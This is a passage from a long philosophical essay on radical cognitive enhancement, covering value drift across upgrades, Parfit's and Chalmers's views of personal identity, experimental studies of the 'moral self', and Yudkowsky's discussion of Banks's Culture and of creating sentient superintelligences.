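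NEJM Clinician's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders* adds that the researchers chose patients at random from clinics in the United States and Canada, and that a drug manufacturer supported the study. Doctors didn't assign the drugs at random, so the comparison can't prove that the drugs caused the disorders, but other evidence makes it likely. A Spanish study, *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson's disease with impulse control disorders*, found that the risk rose with the dose. In a European survey, *The Parkinson's Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, most of these behaviours were less common among people who had stopped taking dopamine agonists than among those still on them. Some had probably stopped because of these behaviours, so the lower rates suggest that the behaviours often fade after people stop taking the drugs.

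Most patients who take these drugs don't develop such a disorder, and disease has already damaged the brains of those who do. But the drugs show that a treatment intended to help people move can also change what they crave.

A person can develop a craving without a change in values. A man who gambles compulsively may hate doing it and ask his doctor for help. Other people welcome their new desires. In 2014 Mariska Mantione and colleagues described a Dutch patient, Mr B, whose obsessive-compulsive disorder was treated with deep brain stimulation, in which implanted electrodes send electrical pulses into the brain. About six months later he developed a passion for Johnny Cash, whose music had never particularly interested him, and listened to almost nothing else. Whenever the stimulator's battery ran down, he went back to his old favourites.

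Patients and their families have reported more harmful changes after deep brain stimulation than a taste for Johnny Cash, including impulsiveness, apathy and mania. How often stimulation changes a person's character is uncertain. In 2018 Frederic Gilbert and colleagues argued that ethicists had put too much weight on a small number of cases, and that the evidence was too weak to show that stimulation itself caused the changes.

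Genetic research is more reassuring. In 2018, Jeanne Savage and colleagues combined data from about 270,000 people and found that genetic variants associated with higher intelligence tended to go with a lower risk of schizophrenia, depressive symptoms and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, and a somewhat higher risk of autism. These correlations don't show what a particular variant would do to a particular person, though if greater intelligence generally made minds fragile, the risk of the first three conditions should have been higher, not lower. But the data cover only the ordinary human range, and Yudkowsky was mostly worried about going beyond it.

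### What adult brains can absorb

Adult brains can also use kinds of input they did not grow up with. Male squirrel monkeys have only two of the three pigments that most humans use to see colour, and they confuse red with green. In 2009 Katherine Mancuso and colleagues injected a virus carrying the human gene for the missing pigment into the eyes of two adult males. After about twenty weeks the monkeys could tell apart colours they had confused all their lives.

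However, many female squirrel monkeys are born with all three pigments, so the males probably already had much of the circuitry they needed. The experiment therefore shows less about additions that are new to a whole species.

Adapting to a new body part can change how the brain represents the old ones. Paulina Kieliba and colleagues (2021) gave volunteers an extra robotic thumb, worn on one hand and controlled by pressing with their big toes. Within five days, the volunteers could use it to pick up several objects at once or build a tower of blocks one-handed, even while doing mental arithmetic. Brain scans then showed that the activity patterns for that hand's natural fingers had become less distinct from one another. This effect seemed to have faded among volunteers who came back about a week later.

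New pigments give the brain extra information and an extra thumb gives it another way to act, and people learn to use new senses and tools throughout their lives. Dopamine agonists act on the system that makes some things more appealing than others. This difference may explain why people adapt easily to an extra thumb but can get into trouble with these drugs. If so, connecting a mind to better instruments should be safer than adjusting its emotions, although a great increase in intelligence might need both.

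### What slowness buys

One commenter on *Growing Up is Hard* suggested enlarging the frontal cortex slightly, giving the brain a few years to adapt, and then enlarging it again. Waiting would also allow time to test each change and undo it if it failed. In the example where the risk rises by one percentage point with each upgrade, suppose the woman can find and reverse nine out of ten cases of damage. Her chance of getting through twenty upgrades without lasting damage then rises from 10 per cent to 81 per cent.

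Some harms take a long time to appear. *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder* (Binck, Pauly and colleagues, 2020) followed patients in Luxembourg for two years and found that impulse-control disorders became more common among those taking dopamine agonists. In a smaller American study by Joseph Bastiaens and colleagues (2013), half of the patients who developed a disorder did so only after 23 months or more on the drugs, and one did so after more than nine years. If the monthly risk of onset were constant, a six-month trial would catch about a sixth of such cases and a five-year trial about five-sixths.

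A mind upgrade could have effects that take even longer to show. If a woman waited ten years after each of twenty upgrades, the series would take two centuries. That might suit someone who doesn't age, but nobody alive today could finish it.

Hurrying may also help, because a smarter person may be better at planning her next upgrade. Yudkowsky compares unassisted enhancement to a race in which people try to become skilful enough at changing themselves before their brains break down. Suppose each upgrade reduces the risk of all later ones by a tenth. The risk of damage then peaks at about 4 per cent around the tenth upgrade before falling. Without any testing, she has a 52 per cent chance of getting through twenty upgrades and a 36 per cent chance of getting through an endless series. Getting better at planning upgrades helps a great deal, but in this example catching mistakes helps more.

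### Value drift by small steps

Testing works best when the woman can recognise a failure. If an upgrade slightly changes her values, she will judge it by the changed values and probably approve. Her values could then drift through a series of changes she welcomes, like those of the composer who gradually stopped caring about music.

Suppose we could measure how much she cares about each thing in her life by dividing 100 points among them. At first, her friends and family get 60 points, music gets 30 and scientific discovery gets 10. Each year an upgrade makes discovery more exciting and moves one point to it from her friends and family. She refuses any upgrade that would shift her priorities by more than two points, but none ever does. After fifty years, her friends and family get 10 points and discovery gets 60.

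This happens because every step goes in the same direction. If each upgrade were equally likely to cause a one-point shift in either direction, the total shift after fifty years would typically be only about seven points. But upgrades of the same kind are likely to push in the same direction.

She could protect herself by letting an earlier version of herself veto upgrades. A recording of that self, or a detailed list of what she cared about then, could stand in for her. Suppose the earlier self rejects any upgrade that would bring the total shift from that self above 15 points.

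| Who can veto an upgrade | Points for friends after 50 years | Points for discovery after 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Only her present self | 10 | 60 |
| Her original self | 45 | 25 |
| Her self of twenty years earlier (the original self for the first twenty years) | 20 | 50 |

Comparing her with her original self limits how far she can drift. If she is instead compared with herself twenty years earlier, the standard changes as she does, so it limits only how fast she drifts. The number of her friends would still fall to zero, but in year 75 instead of year 60.

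A fixed standard gives the least experienced version of her the final say, even though it sounds safer. One of Yudkowsky's commenters argued that people's goals shift all the time without upgrades, and that people are usually happy with the result. There is some evidence of large natural changes. In 2016 Mathew Harris and colleagues compared teachers' ratings of Scottish fourteen-year-olds with ratings of the same people at seventy-seven, and found hardly any relation between the two. But different people made the two sets of ratings, which would weaken the relation even if nobody had changed.

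Being happy with a change afterwards does not show that it was good. Another commenter pointed out that someone who deleted her own intelligence would not regret it. She could also delete her concern for other people and feel no loss. Fischer requires that a change come from reflecting on experience, which would rule out a loss of concern caused directly by an upgrade.

She could also combine the two kinds of veto. Her original self could veto changes to the few commitments she most wants to keep, and a more recent self could judge all other changes.

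### Observers and backups

Other people may notice a change that the person misses. A commenter who had taken the antidepressant Lexapro found it improved his mood and energy, but also drew him into pointless arguments. He thought a less introspective person would not have noticed. Friends might well have noticed the arguments first. Doctors who prescribe dopamine agonists often question a patient's family because the patient may miss such changes.

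When a person becomes much more intelligent, observers who have not upgraded may be unable to tell whether her new priorities reflect a deeper understanding or a fault in her brain. If observers upgrade in the same way at the same time, their values may drift in the same direction as hers. A group whose members used different methods, and upgraded at different times, would be more likely to include someone who could spot a problem.

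A mind running as software could also save a copy before each change and restore it later. Yudkowsky warned that the changed person might then be "murdered or suspended to disk" while the earlier version took her place. One commenter replied that going back soon after a bad change would be no worse than losing a day. But a slow-growing harm might stay hidden for fifty years, and restoring the copy would then erase fifty years of memories and relationships.

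Someone also has to decide whether to restore it. In 2004 Albert Leentjens and colleagues described a Dutch patient with Parkinson's disease who faced a similar choice. With his brain stimulator on, he could move about, but he was manic and ran up large debts. With it off, he could think clearly but was confined to bed. His doctors turned it off and asked him what he wanted. He chose to have it on and live in a psychiatric hospital.

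His doctors could press a switch to return him to a state in which they trusted his judgment, and consult him then. For an upgraded woman, the nearest equivalent would be to run the saved copy beside her and show it her current life. The copy might be horrified by what she had become, and she might think it too limited to understand. She would also have an interest in winning the argument, because the copy would take her place if she lost.

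## A person replaced step by step: does gradual change preserve identity?

In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher of mind David Chalmers (2014) imagines a man, Dave, who has one per cent of his brain replaced each month with a silicon circuit that does exactly the same job. After a hundred months, none of the original brain remains. Dave has behaved normally throughout and noticed no difference. Chalmers, who first published the case in 2010, thinks Dave has very probably survived.

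Chalmers begins with consciousness, since a silicon Dave with no experiences would hardly count as Dave. If the replacements destroyed Dave's consciousness, it would have to either vanish suddenly or fade gradually. He finds it very hard to believe that replacing a single neuron could end a full inner life. Fading seems almost as odd. Dave might come to see in black and white yet still sincerely describe a red sunset, because the circuits keep him functioning as before. Anyone who thinks only living tissue can be conscious has to accept one of these outcomes.

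The argument about identity is similar. If Dave is the same person each month as he was the month before, he is the same person at the end as at the start, because if a is b and b is c, then a is c. A critic would have to name a month in which Dave died. We could then make the replacements smaller, until the critic had to say that swapping one neuron killed him. The critic might answer that survival comes in degrees and that Dave dies little by little. But ordinary brains also replace much of their matter over the years, so by the same reasoning everyone might be dying little by little.

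### From a hundred months to an instant

Chalmers then speeds up the process. If Dave survives replacement over a hundred months, it is hard to see why he wouldn't survive it over a few hours, particularly if he stays awake and his stream of consciousness never breaks. The same goes for replacement over minutes, then seconds, and finally for a machine that replaces his whole brain at once.

If this argument works, speed makes no difference to whether a person survives. But Chalmers also gives an opposing argument. Suppose a machine scans Dave's brain and builds a digital copy without harming him. Most people would say that the original, BioDave, is still Dave and keeps his house and friends, while DigiDave is a copy. If DigiDave isn't Dave while BioDave is alive, it is hard to see how killing BioDave could turn DigiDave into Dave. And replacing a brain instantly amounts to copying it and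 destroying the original.

These arguments can't both be sound. Chalmers thinks an optimist should say that copying splits Dave in two, and he survives in both. A pessimist should say that the intermediate stages matter, because in a gradual replacement each new circuit works alongside the old neurons before they are removed. People think this way about the ship of Theseus. If its owners replace its planks one by one, it seems to remain the same ship, while a duplicate built from scratch would be a new one.

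The British philosopher Derek Parfit had considered the pessimist's reply in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined a surgeon who has to replace all of a patient's defective brain cells with healthy duplicates. She can do it in a hundred operations, each replacing a hundredth of the brain, or she can remove all the old cells before putting any of the duplicates in. The patient ends up with the same brain either way. The only difference is that in the series of operations, each new part spends some time joined to old ones. Parfit could not believe that this small difference could decide whether the patient lived or died.

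Chalmers leans towards optimism but would hesitate before letting anyone destroy his brain and run a copy. He would happily accept gradual replacement, which he considers the safest method. In a 2009 survey that he cites, 38 per cent of the philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives a teletransporter, which destroys the body and builds a duplicate from new matter, while 31 per cent thought it would be death. The 2020 edition included a question about uploading itself, and about 27 per cent chose survival and 54 per cent death.

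Even if the intermediate stages matter to identity, a replacement lasting an hour would have plenty of them, so nothing in this debate supports spreading growth over centuries.

### When the mind changes too

Dave's new circuits leave his mind unchanged, but an upgrade is supposed to change how a person thinks. Chalmers extends his conclusion to upgrades, arguing that it is reasonable to think a person survives if their mind is overhauled one component at a time, with reasonable psychological continuity between each stage and the next. But a long enough series of upgrades could end with someone very unlike the original person.

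Parfit distinguishes psychological connectedness from psychological continuity. A psychological connection is a direct link between a person at two times, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an earlier intention, or still having the same belief or desire. Connectedness comes in degrees, because there can be more or fewer of these links. Parfit calls it strong if, from one day to the next, a person keeps at least half as many connections as nearly everyone does in ordinary life. Continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. A woman of eighty may have few direct connections to herself at eight, but she has many to herself at seventy-nine, who had many to herself at seventy-eight, and so on back to childhood.

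Suppose that 99 per cent of a person's connections survive each year. The share of the original ones left after t years is

$$C(t) = 0.99^t$$

which falls below half in year 69. After a century about 37 per cent remain, and after a thousand years about 43 in every million. The chain never breaks, because the person always keeps 99 per cent of last year's connections. So a woman of a thousand could be fully continuous with the girl she once was and have almost nothing in common with her.

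Real connections don't all fade at the same rate. People rarely forget their first language, and some love their sisters all their lives. If a fifth of the connections were permanent and the rest faded by one per cent a year, the total would fall below half in year 98 but never below 20 per cent. A few lasting commitments therefore make a large difference over a thousand years but little over fifty.

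An immortal who never upgraded would drift away from her early self in the same way. In a 1971 paper, Parfit imagined people whose bodies last forever but whose direct connections reach back only about five hundred years. He suggested that they might use "I" only for the part of their lives to which they are strongly connected, and speak of the rest as belonging to past and future selves.

Parfit also considered what happens if everything about a person changes. In his Combined Spectrum, a surgeon replaces some proportion of Parfit's cells with ones that make him more like the film star Greta Garbo. The cases range from replacing nothing to destroying him and building a copy of Garbo at thirty from new matter. It is clear that Parfit survives in the first case and not in the last, but it is hard to believe that a few extra cells anywhere in between could make the difference. He concluded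 that in the middle cases the question "Would it be me?" has no answer, even for someone who knows exactly which cells and memories have gone.

The spectrum shows that differences that are each too small to end a life can add up to one that does. But its cases are alternative operations on the same man, who undergoes only one of them. If he instead lived through them as stages, a century apart, he would be strongly connected to himself from each day to the next. By Parfit's psychological criterion, he would then survive, even if he ended up with the same mind as the different person a single large operation would have created.

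### Does speed matter in itself?

Imagine a woman who has twenty upgrades. Each one breaks 5 per cent of her remaining connections to her original self, and ordinary life breaks another 1 per cent a year.

| Pace of upgrades | Share lost on the worst day | Share left when the upgrades end | Share left after 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in one day | 64% | 36% | 5% |
| One a year | 5% | 29% | 5% |
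| One every ten years | 5% | 5% | 5% |

After two hundred years, the pace of the upgrades has made no difference to how much of her original self is left. It matters only during the change. If she has every upgrade in one day, she loses more than half of her connections overnight and breaks Parfit's chain. At either of the slower rates, the chain holds. This apparent reason to go slowly depends on Parfit's choice of a day as the unit. If he had counted hours, she could have had the upgrades an hour apart without breaking the chain. His definition rules out a single huge leap, but it gives no natural speed limit for a series of smaller ones.

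Speed could still matter because it may affect how much survives. If she had time after each upgrade to see old friends, go over her memories and resume unfinished projects, she might lose only 2 per cent of her connections instead of 5. She would then have 9 per cent left after two hundred years, nearly twice as many. This helps explain what Yudkowsky's rule that people should grow slowly enough to integrate their new intelligence could mean in practice.

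Animalists, such as the philosopher Eric Olson, think that each of us is a living organism and exists for as long as its life continues, so they would not count psychological connections to decide whether she survives. She would still exist even if she lost all her memories and loyalties. On this view, a biological upgrade can't end her existence at any speed unless it kills her, but replacing her with silicon presumably would end it at some stage, however slowly it was done. Olson allows, though, that what people care about in survival may be separate from identity. An animalist can therefore agree that she will exist after the upgrades and still fear that she will lose everything that made her life worth having.

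Parfit made a similar separation, since he thought that connectedness and continuity matter and identity itself doesn't. *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* uses this view against people who hope to become superhuman. These people are confident they would survive the change because they think a person is only a psychological or physical pattern. But if Parfit is right, that belief removes the usual reason for wanting to survive, which assumes that identity is something deeper. A transhumanist could answer that she wants her projects and friendships to continue, whether or not strict identity does. She should then care a great deal about how many of her connections last, not just whether each stage is connected to the next.

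### Bostrom's conditions, and growing up

In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, Bostrom (2008) argues that radical enhancement could be good for the person who undergoes it. By a posthuman he means someone whose healthy lifespan, intellect or emotional capacity greatly exceeds what people can reach without new technology. He describes a reader who first gains a clearer head and a cured knee, and who by their 170th birthday has art forms and a language that no present human could follow.

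It might be good to be a posthuman and still bad to become one. Bostrom imagines a man, Joe Bloggs, who admits that Joseph Haydn had a better life than his own. Bloggs would gain nothing by turning into Haydn if he lost his own memories, goals, skills and personality, because he might no longer exist to enjoy that life. But someone who becomes posthuman could keep much of what Bloggs would lose.

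Bostrom thinks the case for survival is strongest when the person gains abilities without giving up old ones, and when the change is gradual and she chooses each step freely and competently. It also helps if she can still use her old abilities from time to time, if she keeps her memories, many of her basic desires and many of her relationships, and if the change fits the story she tells about her life.

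Only one of these conditions concerns speed, but a rapid change would make several others harder to meet. A woman can't choose each step separately if the whole change happens at once, and her friends might not keep up with a change that took a weekend. Bostrom doesn't require every condition to be met. He thinks we shouldn't hold enhancement to a stricter standard than emigration, a new career or a religious conversion.

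Bostrom also answers Walter Glannon, a philosopher who argued that nobody should want to live two hundred years because psychological connections couldn't stretch that far. Bostrom can easily imagine projects that would take him centuries, and he expects better memory to preserve the links to the past. In the example of steady fading, an upgrade that raised the share of connections surviving each year from 99 to 99.9 per cent would delay the loss of half of them from year 69 to year 693. Greater mental power might therefore keep a person closer to her early self than staying as she was. Yudkowsky gives the same reason for a minimum rate of growth.

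Bostrom's best argument compares becoming posthuman to growing up. An adult has vastly greater mental powers than she had as a baby, remembers nothing of being one, and has lost some abilities, such as learning a new language without an accent. If she is still the same person by some standard, then someone who becomes posthuman through equally large changes can be the same person by that standard too. If she isn't, then losing that kind of identity isn't bad, since nobody thinks it's bad for children to grow up.

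A baby, however, has very little to lose, because she has no vocation, no marriage and no considered view of what matters. An adult has commitments, and Bostrom admits that these can make enhancement bad for a particular person. If Mr Bloggs is devoted to a wife who badly wants him not to become posthuman, the change might be worse for him overall. Bostrom regards this as a special case and thinks people could keep most of their commitments, often more reliably than before. That is plausible for a commitment to finish a book, but less so for a marriage in which only one partner has become ten times more intelligent.

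### Agar's case for stopping early

The New Zealand philosopher Nicholas Agar supports moderate enhancement within or near the present human range and opposes radical enhancement far beyond it. In *Humanity's End* (2010) he argued that humans rightly value some experiences that beings of another kind would have no reason to value. A woman who turned into such a being would lose what was good in her life and gain goods that mean nothing to her now. Williams's requirement that a future life suit a person's present aims raises a similar worry.

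In *Truly Human Enhancement* (2013), Agar added that a stronger ability isn't always worth more to the person who has it, because beyond some point improvement takes people away from the activities and relationships they care about. He also thought that radical enhancement threatens a person's connection to her own past, because someone whose mind had changed greatly might be unable to imagine what her earlier experiences were like.

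This objection may still apply if the radical change comes in moderate steps. Suppose each upgrade makes a woman 5 per cent more capable. After forty-eight upgrades she is more than ten times as capable as when she began. At every stage she can easily imagine being as she was one upgrade earlier, so no single step feels like a break with her past. But she may be unable to imagine being as she was at the start. She would then have Parfit's chain of continuity without the direct connections that Agar wants her to keep.

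The rest of Agar's objection concerns how far she should go, and slowing down doesn't answer it. He measures enhancement against the present human range, so her later upgrades are radical even if they seem small to her. If conversation with her sister becomes tedious once she is five times as capable, she will lose that friendship whether she gets there in a year or in a century. Going slowly would help if it gave her sister time to upgrade as well. It would also give her time to notice that the conversations were going badly and stop upgrading.

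If her values drift as the friendship fades, though, she might not want to stop. Agar's position is therefore most useful as advice to decide in advance which activities and relationships she won't give up, and to grow only as far as she can keep them.

A defender of radical enhancement can fairly ask why a person's present attachments should carry so much weight. Children who valued their toys above everything would still be wrong to stay children. But parents have been both children and adults, so they can tell a child something about what is coming, whereas no human can offer similar guidance about posthuman life because none has lived it.

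### Choosing what one cannot yet evaluate

L. A. Paul examined decisions of this kind in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Her most vivid example is an offer to become a vampire. All your friends have accepted, and they say that life as a vampire is wonderful but impossible to explain to a human. You can't predict how much you would enjoy it, because you can't know what it is like without trying it. You can't rely on your friends' reports either, because becoming vampires may have changed what they enjoy. Paul thinks that some real choices, such as whether to have a first child, have the same structure.

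The usual way to make a rational choice is to estimate how good each outcome would be and how likely it is. A woman considering a radical upgrade can't estimate how good her life would be afterwards. Even if she could, she would have to decide whether to judge it by her present preferences or by those she would have then. Paul suggests that people in this position can instead choose by asking whether they want to discover what the new life would be like and who they would become.

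Bostrom compares humanity to a tribe in a deep valley. A sage who has climbed the mountain tells them about the plains, forests and sea beyond it, and he thinks they should expect great riches there. But climbing a mountain doesn't change a person's tastes. If the sage had come back with new senses and no interest in farming, the villagers would have had less reason to trust his enthusiasm. Bostrom admits that a favourable judgment, even from the people best placed to make it, doesn't prove that enhancement is good.

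Gradual growth solves part of Paul's problem. A woman who has had one small upgrade knows what that is like and can make a reasonable guess about the next. She can also consult people one step ahead of her, whose preferences are still close to her own. But this only makes the next step clearer. By the time she can judge the twentieth upgrade, her preferences have been through nineteen others, so her original self never judges it.

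The American philosopher Susan Schneider points out that many enthusiasts for enhancement think a person is a pattern of information, but becoming more intelligent changes that pattern. They therefore have to explain how much a pattern can change before it belongs to someone else, and she thinks any line they draw looks arbitrary. If a woman upgrades to develop herself and the result is a different person, the upgrade hasn't developed her. In *Artificial You* (2019), Schneider recommends what she calls metaphysical humility, because nobody knows which theory of identity is true and a mistake could be fatal.

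Gradual change leaves open the option of stopping, though it doesn't settle which theory of personal identity is true. It also preserves identity under more theories than a sudden jump does, because upgrading in small biological steps keeps the organism alive, the stream of consciousness unbroken and each stage psychologically connected to the next. It still doesn't preserve identity under a stricter theory, on which a person lasts only as long as particular commitments or memories do.

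### What people count as the same person

Psychologists have asked ordinary people which changes make someone a different person. Strohminger and Nichols (2014), in *The essential moral self*, told 148 Americans about Jim, whose surgeons repair his injured brain with new tissue. In some versions he loses a mental ability as a result. Participants rated how far they agreed that he was still Jim, from 1 (completely agree) to 7 (completely disagree). The average was 2.3 when his mind was unchanged and 2.7 when he could no longer recognise objects. It rose to 3.7 when he had lost his memories or his desires, and to 4.8 when he had lost his moral conscience.

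They found the same pattern when participants imagined a pill that removes one trait or meeting an old friend after forty years. Molouki and Bartels (2017), in *Personal change and the continuity of the self*, asked 292 people about changes in themselves. In all three cases, the scale ran from 0 (no effect on who the person is) to 100.

| What changes | Someone takes a pill | A friend after forty years | Oneself |
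|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 61 | 62 | 63 |
| Personality | 52 | 45 | 48 |
| Desires and preferences | 40 | 31 | 37 |
| Memories | 39 | 36 | 26 |
| Attention, planning and learning | not included | 38 | not included |
| Perception | 38 | 30 | not included |

Attention, planning and learning are the closest of these to intelligence, and they matter much less than morality. When participants chose which of two traits was more likely to survive reincarnation, they picked "honest" in 89 per cent of the trials that offered it and "smart" in 38 per cent. This suggests that people would see a friend who became cleverer as the same person if she stayed kind and loyal.

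The comparison is less reassuring than it looks, because participants considered one change at a time. Strohminger and Nichols told them that the pill would have no other effects, but a large increase in intelligence would change almost everything else about a person. *Beliefs About the Causal Structure of the Self-Concept* (Chen, Urminsky and Bartels, 2016) proposes that a trait matters to identity when people believe that many of their other traits depend on it. If so, people may see a tenfold increase in intelligence as a threat to identity even if they see slightly better multitasking as harmless.

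People are also more likely to see someone as the same person after a change for the better than after a change for the worse. Tobia (2015), in *Personal identity and the Phineas Gage effect*, started from the case of Gage, a railway worker whose character reportedly got worse after an iron rod went through his head in 1848. Friends said that he was "no longer Gage". Tobia told some participants about a kind Phineas who becomes cruel, and others about a cruel Phineas who becomes kind, with equally large changes in both stories. On a scale from 1 for the same person to 7 for a different one, the average was 3.26 when he became cruel and 2.61 when he became kind.

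Tobia finds a similar reaction to "Flowers for Algernon". Readers tend to see Charlie as the same man after surgery makes him brilliant, but some see his later decline as a kind of death, although it leaves him much as he began. Charlie also becomes more selfish after the surgery, which complicates the example.

People judge themselves in the same way. Participants in the study by Molouki and Bartels gave improvements an average of 27 points out of 100, changes with no stated direction 44, and changes for the worse 50. Getting worse disrupted people's sense of continuity more if they had expected to improve. Molouki, Chen and colleagues suggest in *How personal theories of the self shape beliefs about identity continuity* that people's idea of who they are includes a theory of how they will develop. Someone who had always planned to become more intelligent might therefore feel like herself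 as she did so. This fits Bostrom's condition that an enhancement should suit the person's life story.

By some measures, even improvement can disrupt perceived identity. *Investigating the Moral Self* reports that moral change, whether for better or for worse, disrupts it more than memory loss does. A woman who became far more compassionate than her friends might seem like a stranger to them.

Later work has mostly confirmed these patterns. Feldman and Wong (2025), in *Essential moral self remains unchallenged*, replicated the findings of Strohminger and Nichols. Lee and Feldman repeated experiments from 2014 in which people thought morally good changes reflected someone's "true self" better than bad ones. According to FORRT's *Value Judgments and the True Self*, an entry in a database of replications, they found the same effect at about half the size. Whether a change was good or bad explained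 20 per cent of the relevant variation in answers, down from 39 per cent in the original experiments.

Evidence from real changes supports the same conclusion. In 2015 Strohminger and Nichols published a survey of 248 relatives of people with degenerative brain diseases. Those who had seen the patient's moral character change were the most likely to feel that the patient had become a different person, while memory loss made little difference.

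### What these judgments can show

None of this settles whether Dave or an upgraded woman literally survives. Urminsky and Bartels argue that such studies measure what they call personal continuity, which comes in degrees and differs from both strict identity and mere similarity. People can say that someone "isn't the same person" after a divorce without thinking that anyone has died. Tobia tried to rule out this loose sense by describing one character who believes that Phineas has ceased to exist and another who believes that he has merely changed. Both averages in Tobia's study were below the midpoint of 4, so participants leaned towards survival even when Phineas became cruel.

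Tobia offers two readings of his result. The direction of a change may have no bearing on identity, in which case people's intuitions respond to something irrelevant and philosophers should trust them less. Or identity may depend partly on what is good. Phineas would then still owe his old debts if the accident made him kinder, but perhaps not if it made him crueller. This is strange enough that it is easier to believe the intuitions are unreliable. Collier goes further in *Natural belief in persistent selves*, arguing that our ordinary belief in a lasting self rests on psychological bias and has little evidence behind it.

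The judgments are better evidence of how other people would treat someone who had changed, including whether friends would stay friends and whether courts would hold her to old contracts. If a woman wants to keep her relationships as she grows, which is one of Bostrom's conditions, the experiments suggest she should protect her kindness and honesty even more carefully than her memories. But the participants rated ordinary human changes, and nobody knows how they would react to a friend whose thoughts they could no longer follow.

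Participants also decided for themselves what counted as an improvement. Tobia tested this with a story of Parfit's, in which a young Russian socialist who expects to inherit large estates signs a document giving the land to the peasants. Only his wife can revoke it. He asks her to promise not to do so, even if he later changes his mind, because a man without his ideals would no longer be him. In middle age he does change his mind. Participants saw a greater break in identity in this story than in a reversed one, where the young man opposes giving the land away and later comes to favour it. But the average for Parfit's version was only 3.63 out of 7, so they still leaned slightly towards the view that he was the same man and could release his wife from her promise. If a woman left similar instructions before her first upgrade, her friends might side with the person she had become.

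## The Culture and its Minds: should humans grow up or create their superiors?

The humans in Banks's Culture novels live in perfect health for about four hundred years and then usually choose to die. Glands in their brains release pleasant drugs on request. They don't need money, because their society can make far more than anyone wants. Many live on Orbitals, enormous ring-shaped artificial worlds. The Minds look after the Orbitals and the larger ships, and could do almost any job better than a human.

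In *Amputation of Destiny*, Yudkowsky objects that the Culture's humans never seem to get smarter as they age, and he suspects that this is connected with their decision to die. In both respects they resemble Elina Makropulos. It seems obvious to him that they should grow into Minds themselves.

Some of Banks's readers discussed why the Culture's humans stay as they are. Civilisations in the novels can Sublime, which means leaving the material world for a higher form of existence, and one commenter suggested that the Culture consists of the people who never wanted to become anything greater. Another gave a literary reason, that Banks had only a human brain to imagine a superintelligence with. Either way, the novels aren't evidence that real people would make the same choice.

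### Living by one's own strength

People in the Culture who want something ask a Mind, which provides it instead of telling them to work it out. Yudkowsky had discussed this kind of dependence a week earlier in another Fun Theory essay, "Living By Your Own Strength". Hunter-gatherers strung their own bows and wove their own baskets, whereas people today rely on tools they couldn't make and don't understand. He accepts that modern life requires specialisation, but thinks people with more time and more powerful minds could regain many of these abilities.

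Living by your own strength therefore means relying mainly on abilities you have made part of yourself. It doesn't rule out teachers, since the hunter learned bow-making from somebody. A woman who studies enough medicine to work out her own cure has gained something that a patient cured by a Mind hasn't.

This ideal complicates Yudkowsky's advice to grow. A citizen of the Culture would presumably become a Mind by asking a Mind to upgrade her. Intelligence given to her would be no more her own strength than a house given to her, at least until she learned to use it. To make it her own, she would have to help design her upgrades or work to master each one, which is another reason to take them slowly.

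The Culture offers its humans difficult games, but Yudkowsky complains that the results have no lasting effect on anyone's life. Banks seems to have seen the problem. Jernau Gurgeh, the hero of *The Player of Games*, is one of the Culture's best players and is bored. He recovers his excitement in a distant empire where a game decides who rules. But even there he isn't living by his own strength, because the Culture's agents have manipulated him into going so that his play will help bring the empire down. They explain this to him only afterwards.

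### The trouble with Aslan

Yudkowsky thinks the Culture's main problem is the same as Narnia's. In C. S. Lewis's story, four children help to defeat the White Witch, but the talking lion Aslan could have done it without them. The Culture's humans are in the same position. Some feel useful because they join Contact, the organisation that tries to improve less advanced civilisations, but the Minds could do that work faster. He adds that good works can't be the whole justification for a life, since a society might run out of people to rescue.

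He asks readers to imagine having the same health, wealth and prospect of growth, but with no Minds nearby. He then asks whether they would want someone to create new superintelligences or would rather remain the main characters.

Being a main character can mean being the most capable person around, making choices that have consequences, or having authority over what happens next. A Mind takes away the first just by existing. Whether it takes away the others depends on how it behaves, and a Mind that deflected asteroids and otherwise left people alone would take away very little. A machine with no inner life could still remove all challenge by solving every problem on request. So this argument supports restraint by any superior system, conscious or not. It counts against creating Minds in particular only because they would be people, who could reasonably want a part in the story themselves.

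Banks gave his own answer in *Look to Windward*. A composer asks the Mind of an Orbital whether it could write a symphony as good as his, and it could. The Mind compares him to climbers who struggle up a mountain and find that others have flown to the summit for a picnic. People still climb mountains even though they could fly. This answer works well for symphonies and mountains, where much of the value lies in doing the thing, but poorly for a rescue, since nobody would admire a doctor who took two days to climb to an injured man when she could have flown.

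Board games offer some evidence of how superior minds affect people. Huge numbers of people still play chess decades after computers overtook them. Tournaments exclude the computers, though, which fits Yudkowsky's suggestion that superintelligences should stay off the humans' playing field. In Go, the champion Lee Sedol retired in 2019, three years after losing to the program AlphaGo, and said that AI had become an opponent nobody could defeat. But Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) examined more than five million moves by professional players and found that the players' decisions improved after superhuman programs appeared.

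One commenter hoped that humans would stay useful through trade, because a country gains by specialising even if it is worse at making everything. Another replied that humans use matter and energy that could support more Minds. In his example, two Minds make 1,000 widgets and 2,000 gadgets a year, while a Mind and a human make 501 widgets and 1,000 gadgets. Trade helps humans who already have resources, but gives nobody an economic reason to let them keep those resources.

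### Creating someone is hard to undo

Another argument for delaying creation doesn't depend on what humans find satisfying. In *Can't Unbirth a Child*, published the day before, Yudkowsky imagines a lonely AI that creates trillions of others, each a separate person. They are peaceful, support themselves and care for one another, but they are also passionate about making giant cheesecakes, and they ask for the right to vote.

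With eight billion humans and eight trillion AIs, humans would have about 0.1 per cent of the votes. Denying the AIs the vote would mean running an apartheid state, while granting it would hand nearly the whole future over to cheesecake. Yudkowsky sees no good way out once such AIs exist, so he recommends not creating them.

Programmers can delete or rewrite an ordinary program that turns out badly, but they can't do that to a person without wronging her. They can add sentience, the capacity for subjective experience, to a nonsentient system later, but they can't decently take it away. Yudkowsky therefore wants the first superintelligence to be nonsentient if possible. Even one sentient superintelligence might cause trouble, because it could run a trillion lines of thought at once, and each might count morally as much as a human being.

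None of this assumes that machines matter less than people. Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2011) argue in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* that two beings with the same abilities and experiences have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. Yudkowsky wants to delay creating new minds because their moral claims would be real. A forum summary of his essay *Nonsentient Optimizers* adds that whoever creates a new kind of person has to make sure its life is worth living, and nobody yet knows what that would take for a mind very unlike ours.

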